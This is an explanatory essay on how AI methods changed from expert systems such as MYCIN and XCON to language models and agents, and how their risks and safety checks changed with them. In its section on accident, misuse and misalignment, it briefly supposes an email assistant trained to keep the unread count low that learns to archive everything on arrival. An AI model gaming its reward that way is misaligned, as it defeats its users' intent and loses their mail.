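# From Expert Systems to Large Language Models: How Changes in Method Changed the Risks of AI

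## The methods in outline and six questions for comparing their risks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks that normally require human judgement, such as diagnosing an illness, recognising a face or answering a letter. Since 1980 its practitioners have written down specialists' knowledge as rules, fitted statistical models to records of past cases and, later, trained large neural networks on images, sound and text. In the 2020s they built single models that can do many tasks, and some of these models now operate a computer with little supervision. The risks changed along with the methods, because how a program fails depends a good deal on how it was built.

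The methods differ mainly in whether people wrote the program's behaviour or the program learned it from data. In a written program, a person decides in advance what should happen in each kind of case and states it as an instruction. In a learned program, people choose the examples, the general form of the calculation and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure determines the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, makes the same distinction between today's leading models, which learn to do tasks from data, and conventional software, which follows hand-written instructions.

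### One task, three methods

Detecting spam (unsolicited bulk email) is a convenient example because researchers have tried it with rules, with statistics and through conversation with a language model.

Microsoft's Outlook 2000 filtered spam by rule, using 58 keyword patterns. One pattern flagged any message whose body contained ",000", "!!" and "$" together. Anyone can read that pattern and see why it would stop an advertisement for easy money, but also a colleague's excited note about winning a grant. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested the patterns on 1,099 messages from one researcher's mailbox, 481 of them spam (*An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, 2000). The patterns caught 53% of the spam, and 95% of the messages they flagged were spam. To improve the filter, someone had to write more patterns and keep revising them as spammers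 changed their vocabulary.

The same researchers then tried a fitted statistical model, the naive Bayes classifier. A person first sorts old mail into spam and legitimate. The program counts, for each of a chosen set of words, the share of spam messages that contain it and the share of legitimate messages that do. For a new message it combines those shares by Bayes' theorem:

P(spam | words) = P(spam) × ∏ P(wordᵢ | spam) ÷ [P(spam) × ∏ P(wordᵢ | spam) + P(legitimate) × ∏ P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

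Here P(spam) is the share of spam in the sorted mail, ∏ means "multiply over all the words", and each term records whether the word is present or absent. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, that one word occurs in 30% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, and that another occurs in 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. For a message with both words, the spam side comes to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 and the legitimate side to 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the probability of spam is 0.06 ÷ 0.061, or about 98%. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class, which they are not. Even so, with 50 words and no one specifying which of them suggested spam, it caught 84% of the spam, and its flags were right as often as those of the hand-made patterns.

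Developers train a language model to predict text, and a user directs it by typing a request, called a prompt. It can identify spam without a spam rule or a collection of sorted mail. In *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT for Spam Email Detection*, Si, Wu and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to "pretend you are a junk mail detection expert" and to answer "spam" or "ham", meaning legitimate mail. It sometimes replied "neutral" or "ambiguous" instead, which they fixed by adding a sentence to the prompt. On a collection of 5,572 English messages, ChatGPT was right 83% of the time without any examples, while naive Bayes was right 96% of the time after training on four fifths of the collection. On a collection of only 58 Chinese messages, ChatGPT did better than naive Bayes, 84% to 74%, because naive Bayes had only 29 messages to learn from.

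Developers have long since surpassed the model that produced those figures, but the task is still not easy for newer models. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 23,100 emails, most of them synthetic variants of real ones. Working from subject and body alone, it passed only 33 phishing messages (attempts to steal information by deception) as valid, but it recognised just 29% of the spam and marked most of the rest as valid. The researchers attribute this to how little spam differs from ordinary marketing. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had made the related point in 2000 that blind mass mailing makes a message spam, whatever it contains. A filter that reads only the message has to infer from the wording whether it was sent that way.

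### Models, parameters and training

A model, in this technical sense, is a calculation that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training automatically adjusts the parameters to lower a measured error or raise a reward. The naive Bayes filter with 50 words has 101 parameters, made up of two shares for each word and the overall proportion of spam. All of them come from counting sorted mail, and a person can still state what each one means.

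A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, called "neurons" because they loosely resemble those in the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. Training starts with arbitrary weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the process over a very large number of examples. These networks differ from the spam filter as much in size as in design. Kimi-K2, a recent language model, has about a trillion parameters.

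A model is usually only one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Engineers write much of the surrounding software by hand, including code that may block harmful requests and code that lets a model use tools. Even the naive Bayes filter has a written part, since a person sets the probability threshold for blocking a message. So a single system often combines written and learned behaviour.

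### The methods from 1980 to 2026

Two histories of AI give roughly the same order of events. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) sorts the methods by where their knowledge came from, and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the commercial boom in expert systems with the present one in language models. The table follows their outline and adds the reasoning models and agents that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

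| Years of prominence | Method | Source of the behaviour | Representative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Expert systems | If-then rules taken from human specialists | R1, also called XCON, which configured minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation |
| 1990s and 2000s | Statistical learning | Patterns fitted to past cases, described by features that people chose | The naive Bayes spam filter of Sahami and colleagues (1998) |
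| From 2012 | Deep neural networks | Features and patterns learned together from raw images, sound or text | AlexNet (2012), which classified photographs |
| From about 2020 | General-purpose pretraining | Prediction of text across very broad data, then a user's prompt | GPT-3 (2020) |
| From 2024 | Reasoning models | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems worked out in intermediate steps | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
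| 2025 and 2026 | Agents | A model working in a loop with tools, toward a goal that a user states | Claude Code (2025), which writes and runs software |

The dates mark when a method dominated, and its origins usually lie much earlier. MYCIN, the best-known medical expert system, dates from the 1970s. Neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, are older than the expert systems they appear to have replaced. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, traces them to the 1940s, and Dhar cites Frank Rosenblatt's network of 1958. Senator recalls that researchers largely dropped that line of work after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the simple networks of the day could not compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

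The older methods did not disappear. According to Senator, rule processing became a feature of Oracle's and other database systems and stopped attracting attention as AI. Statistical methods remain in use because they take less computing time. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of sorting news stories into four topics. Naive Bayes, trained on 10,000 labelled stories, and a language model with 27 billion parameters, given no examples, both scored 89%. Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per story and the language model about 13 seconds. The language model was better at judging whether the writers of product reviews were pleased, scoring 98% to naive Bayes's 88%.

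All three approaches can be used on a single inbox. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) examined a personal email assistant that had been labelling messages by keyword, with some labels left over from an earlier language model. Nobody had checked the stored labels until he did so on 231 emails. The labels were right 28% of the time, while labelling every message an "update" would have been right 57% of the time. He had picked the emails to cover all the stored labels evenly, so the 28% does not measure everyday accuracy. After he rebuilt the assistant, a language model classified 102 of the next 129 emails and hand-written rules handled the other 27.

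### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Any of these systems can cause harm in three ways. In an accident, the system has the right task but does it badly, as when the spam filter discards a job offer. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, such as a fraudster who has a language model write convincing phishing messages. In misalignment, the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, an email assistant trained to keep the unread count low might learn to archive everything on arrival. It would be doing well at the goal its training rewarded, and better training toward that goal would make the problem worse.

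The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies risks a little differently. It separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include unreliability and loss of human control, corresponding roughly to accident and misalignment. It adds systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets, that can arise from wide adoption even when every system works as intended. It also warns that the evidence is uneven. Harms from AI-generated media now have solid empirical support, while the evidence for risks that depend on future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

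One event can belong to more than one class. A fraudster who rewords a message until it gets past a filter is both misusing a language model and exploiting an accident in the filter. The classes are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. More testing does little to stop a determined criminal, and controlling access to a system does not fix a goal that its developers specified badly.

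### Six questions to ask of any method

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to risk. Androutsopoulos and colleagues scored their filters under several assumptions about what happened to a blocked message. If the message was returned with a request to resend it to another address, both the keyword patterns and naive Bayes were better than no filter. If it was deleted immediately, and losing a legitimate message counted as badly as letting 999 spam messages through, both were worse than no filter. Similarly, in Lucca's inbox, a fitted statistical classifier had the highest accuracy on every decision, though often by margins too small to be sure of. But it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or some other action, while the best language model ignored 3.

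A comparison of risks therefore has to consider both how a system came to behave as it does and the setting in which it is used. Six questions cover most of this.

1. What determined the behaviour? It may have been a rule that somebody wrote, examples that somebody collected, a reward that somebody defined, or the wording of a request. The answer tells an engineer where to look when something goes wrong, and tells everyone else whose decision it was.

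2. Can its reasons be read? An explanation is useful for safety only if it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible account composed afterwards may reassure a user without revealing the fault.

3. Can its abilities be known before use? Developers need to know what a system fails at and also what it can do that nobody asked for. Tests supply evidence about the cases in the test, and somebody has to judge how far that evidence carries over to the cases that will turn up later.

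4. How many uses depend on one system? A faulty pattern in one person's filter spoils one inbox. The same fault in a component that a thousand products share will appear in all of them, probably at the same time.

5. What could a hostile user get from it? This takes in the help that a system would give to anyone who asked, the help that a person could extract by getting round its safeguards, and whatever an attacker could make it do to somebody else.

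6. What can it do before a person checks? A program that labels an email leaves the decision to its reader. One that drafts a reply leaves the reader a chance to correct it. If it sends the reply, or deletes the message, the first person to notice a mistake may be the one it has harmed.

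## How a rule-based expert system reached its conclusions

MYCIN was one of the first expert systems, programs that apply specialists' if-then rules to a narrow problem. A group at Stanford University began building it in 1972 to advise doctors on severe infections such as bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Doctors often must start treating these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence.

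The group's history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides the program into two main parts. The knowledge base held the facts and rules about infections, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them. Two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied the early rules at project meetings. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly turned what they said into a working program so the physicians could see what their rules led to and correct them.

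### Rules and certainty factors

One of the shorter rules, Rule 009, comes to this in English:

> IF the organism is gram-negative and round, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

"Gram-negative" describes how bacteria react to a standard laboratory dye, and *Neisseria* is a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 (Shortliffe, 1976, *Details of the Consultation System*) and almost 500 by 1978.

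The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to +1 (definitely true). It measures how strongly a specialist would believe the conclusion if the conditions certainly held. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN reduced the factor in proportion. For example, if the certainty that the organism was round and gram-negative was 0.5, Rule 009 would support *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

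Several rules often bore on the same conclusion. For two supporting pieces of evidence with certainty factors x and y, the combined certainty is

x + y(1 − x)

When two pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the second closed a fraction y of the gap between x and complete certainty. Factors of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, gave 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The order of the evidence did not affect the result, and the total could never exceed 1. Evidence against a conclusion had a negative factor and lowered the total.

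*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a printout from a real consultation. The certainty that an organism was *E. coli* was 0.47 after one rule, 0.55 after the next and 0.74 after a third. By the formula, the third rule must have contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is about 0.74. MYCIN also gave a certainty of 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides* and 0.4 that it was *Klebsiella*. These numbers were not probabilities, because the probabilities of rival identities cannot add up to more than 1. Statisticians later criticised the assumptions behind the certainty figures.

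The exact values of the certainty factors seem to have mattered less than one might expect. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter from the project, reports that William Clancey and Gregory Cooper varied them widely and found that MYCIN's treatment decisions hardly changed. MYCIN's builders concluded that the facts a rule connected mattered more than the number attached to it.

### From a goal to a question

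MYCIN mainly used backward chaining. It started with a goal, which was a conclusion to establish, and looked for rules that could establish it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and the program continued until it reached facts it already had or could ask for. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a set of University of Texas course notes, summarizes the method without certainty factors: if the goal is already a known fact, accept it; if a rule concludes it, try to prove each of that rule's conditions; otherwise, ask the user.

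In the consultation printed by Scott and colleagues, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

1. The goal was to identify the organism. MYCIN had asked the doctor directly in question 7 and then turned to its rules.
2. Rule 003 could suggest an identity by comparing the organism with known members of its category. This made the category a new goal.
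3. Rule 037 could suggest the category. It required an organism that was gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative" (able to live with or without oxygen), and an infection that the patient had not caught in hospital.
4. MYCIN had already established the first three conditions. It had no rule for working out the fourth, so it asked the doctor.

If the answer was favourable, Rule 037 would support the category *Enterobacteriaceae* with a factor of 0.8, and MYCIN could go back to Rule 003. Since most rules gave only partial support, the program had to consider every rule relevant to a conclusion before weighing the alternatives, rather than stop at the first rule that succeeded.

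### What WHY and HOW printed

The doctor could type WHY instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions. When the doctor did so at question 15, MYCIN first restated the request in full to show how it had interpreted the word. It then printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, listed the three conditions of Rule 037 already established, and gave the rule's remaining condition and conclusion. In response to a second WHY, MYCIN moved one step up the chain of rules and explained that the category mattered because Rule 003 would use it to identify the organism.

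HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When a doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027, which supported that conclusion at 0.8 and the alternative, an organism that lives without oxygen, at 0.2. When asked how it had determined that the organism was gram-negative, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. A doctor who doubted the advice could therefore trace it to a particular rule or to an answer typed a few minutes earlier.

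These explanations described MYCIN's actual reasoning because the program drew them from a record it kept during the consultation. The record listed each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded or failed. The WHY and HOW commands looked up the relevant part of the record, and the program translated the rules into English using templates for the 60 basic elements that made them up. A language model's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to describe how the model produced that answer.

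The method had two weaknesses. Scott and colleagues note that the explanation program did not read the inference engine's code. Programmers had written its knowledge of how the engine worked into the explanation routines by hand, so changing the engine without updating those routines could have made the explanations wrong. The second weakness was that the rules usually left out the medical reasons behind them. Rule 145, for example, excludes five antibiotics when a patient has meningitis but gives no reason, so a doctor could see exactly which rule MYCIN had applied and still be unable to judge whether it was right. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that builders should write down the knowledge that justifies the rules, along with the strategy behind the order of reasoning, so that people can understand and modify a system.

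### The blinded test on meningitis

Before running its best-known study of MYCIN, the Stanford group had evaluated the system twice on bacteremia. In the first evaluation, five Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75% of it. In the second, five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere reviewed its advice on another 15 cases and again approved about 75% overall. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, the group brought in the outside reviewers after critics of the first evaluation pointed out that prescribing habits differ between regions and asked for a test beyond Stanford.

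All these reviewers knew that they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked an "adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The group had hoped for 90% approval before putting MYCIN into clinical use, but no one had measured whether the same reviewers would approve that much of a human specialist's advice.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal and bacterial cases, and at most three could be viral. A written summary of each case covered the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and progress before treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN on the summaries without altering the program. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists,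 a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. All eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The specialists saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. For each case, they recorded the treatment they would have chosen and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

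| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Cases, out of 10, acceptable to most evaluators | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
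| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN, three of those specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients missed no treatable pathogen. The treating doctors achieved this partly by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Five of the seven misses in the table came from one case of tuberculous meningitis. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most of the evaluators preferred two drugs together.

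The study supports the claim that MYCIN, given a good written summary of a hard case, chose drugs about as well as specialists at a leading medical school, but not that it chose better. MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by two ratings out of 80. The ten prescribers differed by more than chance would explain (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but that test covers the whole group, including the student.

In a later analysis of the same data, reported in *The Problem of Evaluation*, Reed Letsinger found that two evaluators chosen at random would disagree about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten. For comparison, he scored each evaluator's own treatments using the other evaluators' ratings. The evaluators averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. Their scores may be inflated, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own treatments.

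Ten cases provide very little evidence about rare errors. A program that missed the pathogen in one out of five hard cases would still have about an 11% chance of missing none in ten such cases (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small number as their main limitation, although they had also tried the program less formally on several hundred other cases. They had chosen the ten for variety and difficulty, so the results are not an estimate of performance on typical patients. Because MYCIN treated nobody in the study, the results also cannot show whether patients would have done better with it.

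MYCIN never entered routine use. It ran on a large shared computer, and a doctor had to type in all the patient's information in response to its prompts. The commercial argument for expert systems came from a different kind of work.

### XCON and forward chaining

Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX minicomputers as separately ordered parts. Sales staff, who were not always technical experts, had to specify every cable, connection and piece of software, and customers often received machines with something missing. In 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, a program later known as XCON, to turn an order into a complete, workable configuration.

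R1 used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whatever rules those facts satisfy. If a program has the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it adds B, which satisfies the second rule, so it adds C. In a simplified example, an order lists a disk drive but no controller to run it. One rule adds a controller. The controller needs a slot, so if the cabinet is full, another rule adds an expansion cabinet. A third rule adds the cable to connect the two cabinets. Each addition changes the facts and may satisfy more rules, and the process continues until no rule can add anything new.

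Each system's direction of chaining suited its task. A doctor consulting MYCIN was considering a limited set of possible organisms and still had much information to gather, so working back from the goal kept the questions relevant. A salesperson's order supplied most of the facts at the start, and there were far too many possible configurations to test one at a time, so it made sense to work forward from the order.

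Digital put the program into use at its plant in Salem, New Hampshire, in 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98%. One estimate put the saving at $25 million a year, because Digital gave away fewer parts to make up for technicians' mistakes, assembled machines faster and had more satisfied customers. A later estimate was "tens of millions". Both estimates depend on a guess about what Digital would have spent without the program, so they are less certain than the count of orders. The savings also need to be weighed against the cost of maintaining XCON, which had more than 10,000 rules by 1989.

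### The market in the 1980s

The technique was easy to sell because the rules were separate from the inference engine. The Stanford group removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the software for reasoning, asking questions and explaining. The result, EMYCIN (for "essential MYCIN"), was a shell, an expert system without the rules. Software companies developed commercial shells, and their customers used them to copy the skills of scarce specialists or to preserve those skills after the specialists left. Digital built further systems to help its sales staff choose components and to plan the sites where customers would install their machines.

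Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig estimate in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That total includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware as well as expert systems. They report that the chemical company DuPont alone had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development.

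## How expert systems failed and how their builders tried to make them safe

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example of dangerous advice from MYCIN, a program that had matched specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis. If a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy observed that the patient would most likely be dead long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, and replacing the fluid is the urgent part of the treatment.

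McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually gave no warning when a case fell outside it. MYCIN covered meningitis and blood infections. It could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. It handled cholera like any other infection, by looking for a drug to use against the organism.

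A word missing from MYCIN's vocabulary did less harm. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the Stanford group had finished the program, and anyone who typed in the name of a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but the doctor knew to look elsewhere. Entering "cholera" was more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the word and printed its advice in the usual form.

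McCarthy wrote that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea in his example needed treatment and would find out how to treat it from another source. MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. The specialists he asked disagreed about whether that was enough. Some would have let doctors buy MYCIN on cassette for their own microcomputers, provided that somebody kept its knowledge current. Others thought it was nowhere near ready, because it could not recognise its own limits. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. On either view, safety depended partly on the doctor, so McCarthy's answer is reassuring only where a competent person reads the advice before anyone acts on it.

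### Readable rules in an unreadable system

Anyone could read a single rule in an expert system, but it was much harder to predict what thousands of them would do together. The best-documented case is XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Its performance was still satisfactory, but Digital was finding the system increasingly hard to change.

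Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. Each changed rule could in principle affect any of the other 6,199, for instance by adding a fact that triggered one of them. There were about 19.2 million possible pairs of rules (6,200 × 6,199 ÷ 2). Most pairs did not interact, but an engineer could not tell which ones did by reading one rule at a time. Some faults would also have occurred only when three or more rules combined.

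Suppose one rule adds a second cabinet whenever the first is full, and somebody later writes another rule that rearranges the boards in a full cabinet to free a slot. Both rules are sensible, but neither refers to the other, and the machine the customer receives depends on which rule the program applies first.

The usual way of repairing such programs made this worse. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, described it in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). Developers added a new rule whenever they found a case that the old rules did not cover, which usually produced a program whose behaviour was poorly understood and hard to predict. He had read that XCON had become a "maintenance nightmare". He believed that ordinary software engineering could have produced a better program, since engineers had designed the VAX from well-understood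 components. Digital chose to keep using rules, but it developed a more structured rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

An expert system's knowledge also went out of date if nobody updated it. Active work on MYCIN ended in late 1978, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter in the Stanford group's history of the project. Over the next five years, a new family of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed the treatment of several common infections. MYCIN had no rules about these drugs. Its good result on the meningitis cases therefore applied to the medicine of the late 1970s, and the program could not detect that medical practice had changed.

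The group's next medical system, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer chemotherapy. The group chose this field partly because hospitals already had written treatment plans that it could turn into rules. A consultation with MYCIN could last from 30 minutes to an hour, much of it spent retyping laboratory results. A consultation with ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the doctor would have filled in anyway. The doctor then accepted or changed the recommended treatment. The clinic at Stanford began using ONCOCIN on a limited basis in May 1981.

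### Cyc and common sense written by hand

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked the background knowledge that people share, and he set out to supply it. His staff wrote down, in a formal language, facts too obvious to appear in textbooks, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. A program could then fall back on this general knowledge when its specialist rules ran out. In the cholera case, it might have combined the fact that severe fluid loss can kill within days with the fact that a drug cannot help a patient who has already died. *Conceptions of the Social that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, a critique of the project, calls Cyc a "mega-expert system", which is fair because Lenat kept the method and enlarged the knowledge base.

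Cyc outlasted the expert-system boom by decades. Its staff entered millions of statements, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold the technology for particular applications. But by the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had not become the general collection of common-sense knowledge that would stop other programs from being brittle.

In a 1985 essay, reprinted that year in *Computers and People*, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman had given a reason to expect difficulty. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. The friend deals with them using experience that neither person would have thought to put into words. Nobody knows beforehand which experience will be needed, so nobody can tell when a written list of it is long enough. Cyc's history is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, since a project can also fall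 short because of its design or budget.

### Checking a rule base

Even when builders could not supply everything a system needed, they could check what they had written for mistakes. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of checking. Verification is checking whether the developers built the system correctly, and validation is checking whether they built the right system, mainly by judging the quality of its decisions.

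Verification focused on the rules, and much of it was automatic. A program searched them for anomalies, meaning odd patterns that might be errors. The examples in the table are invented.

| Anomaly | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | Two rules reach the same conclusion, and one has an extra condition that makes no difference | "If fever, test the blood" and "if fever and cough, test the blood" |
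| Conflicting rules | The same conditions lead to contradictory conclusions | "If the cabinet is full, add a cabinet" and "if the cabinet is full, do not add a cabinet" |
| Circular rules | A chain of rules leads back to its own starting point | "If A, then B" and "if B, then A" |
| Unreachable rule | Nothing can ever satisfy one of the rule's conditions | A rule needs a test result that the program never requests or works out |
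| Missing rule | A term is on the developers' list but no rule deals with it | The list of organisms includes one that no rule can identify |

These checks caught real mistakes, especially in rule bases too large for one person to remember. But the anomalies they found were not always errors. Some commercial shells deliberately allowed conflicting rules so that they could offer several conclusions, and MYCIN routinely collected evidence for rival organisms before weighing it. The checks could also miss errors. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that completeness checks cannot establish that a system's knowledge is complete. Such checks compare the rules with a list of terms that the developers drew up. If nobody put dehydration on the list, a checker would not report that no rule mentions it, and a rule base that recommends only tetracycline for cholera could pass every check in the table.

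Another kind of check used knowledge of the subject. TEIRESIAS, a program that Randall Davis wrote for MYCIN, examined new rules as specialists added them. O'Keefe and O'Leary explain the idea with a description of a living room, which is probably incomplete if it has no couch and probably wrong if it includes a bathtub. But someone has to supply these expectations, and they also need checking and updating.

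Validation meant comparing a system's advice with that of experts, as Yu and colleagues did for MYCIN. Experts were scarce and expensive, which was often why a company had wanted the system. It was also hard to decide when to run the test, because the systems kept changing. If half of XCON's rules changed in a year, a thorough test would cover only about half of the rules in use a year later. O'Keefe and O'Leary also worried that a well-designed screen could make bad advice seem credible.

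### Sound programs and safe ones

John Fox, a British researcher in medical AI, argued that good engineering of this kind was necessary but would not make a system safe. A sound program does what its specification requires, but a safe one must also avoid causing harm, including in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. For example, a program could apply a correct dosing rule without error and still injure a patient whose kidneys had begun to fail since the last blood test.

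*Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), an editorial, described growing concern about catastrophic errors, and about catastrophes whose causes no one could establish afterwards. Some people were already calling for restrictions on unsupervised systems where lives were at stake. Fox drew his requirements partly from studies of good human experts, who know when to make an exception to a rule and which decisions to leave alone. He wrote that a decision system should be able to recognise that a decision is needed and change its goals as circumstances change. People should be able to find the reasons for an error, and where practical a skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the system. He did not think even a clever combination of logic and probability was an adequate basis for fully autonomous decisions.

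Fox pursued these ideas in the early 1990s through the Rigorously Engineered Decisions project, and later in *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book with Subrata Das. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson list four approaches to safety from the literature on medical advice programs. Three are careful software engineering, quality control of the medical content, and documentation that outsiders can review. The fourth is to manage hazards explicitly while the system is running. This addresses the gap that soundness leaves, because the system looks for signs of danger whatever its ordinary rules have concluded.

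ELEKTRA, a railway interlocking built in Austria, used an expert system as a safety check. An interlocking prevents signallers from setting signals and points (movable track) in a combination that could make trains collide. Engineers at ITT Austria, later Alcatel Austria, began developing ELEKTRA in 1985. They gave it two channels with different designs, so that one design error was unlikely to make both fail. An ordinary program did the interlocking work, and a separate rule-based module checked that its commands were safe. The prototype of that module held between 100 and 200 safety conditions written as rules. The first installation opened in 1989, and Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reported a new one with 188 sets of points in the marshalling yard at Wels.

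Rules suited this job for reasons that did not apply to MYCIN. Track, points and signals make up a closed world that engineers can list in full, and they can review a couple of hundred rules one by one. A railway also has a safe state, since the checker can refuse a command and the trains will wait. Medicine often has no equivalent, because a patient may die from going untreated as well as from the wrong drug.

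Few suppliers followed Fox's lead. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, he said he had naively expected AI companies to accept a duty of care like that of drug manufacturers. Companies had instead concentrated on winning and keeping customers. Proving a product safe is expensive, he said, and may reveal that it does not work as well as claimed. He concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation. Safety standards and liability law did develop, but largely for software and machinery in general.

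### The dispute over military use

The largest argument about expert systems in dangerous settings concerned weapons. In October 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Strategic Computing Program, with an estimated cost of $600 million over its first five years. Expert systems were central to its three planned applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

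DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) began its case with an example of brittleness, a radar that tracked aircraft automatically until an enemy tried a new tactic. Four planes approached together and then split off in four directions. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The logic was simple to correct, but programmers had to write and test the change back home and have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt to the unexpected, because battles were becoming too fast and complicated for people to manage alone. It argued that the new systems would make a major war less likely. It also expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automatic systems.

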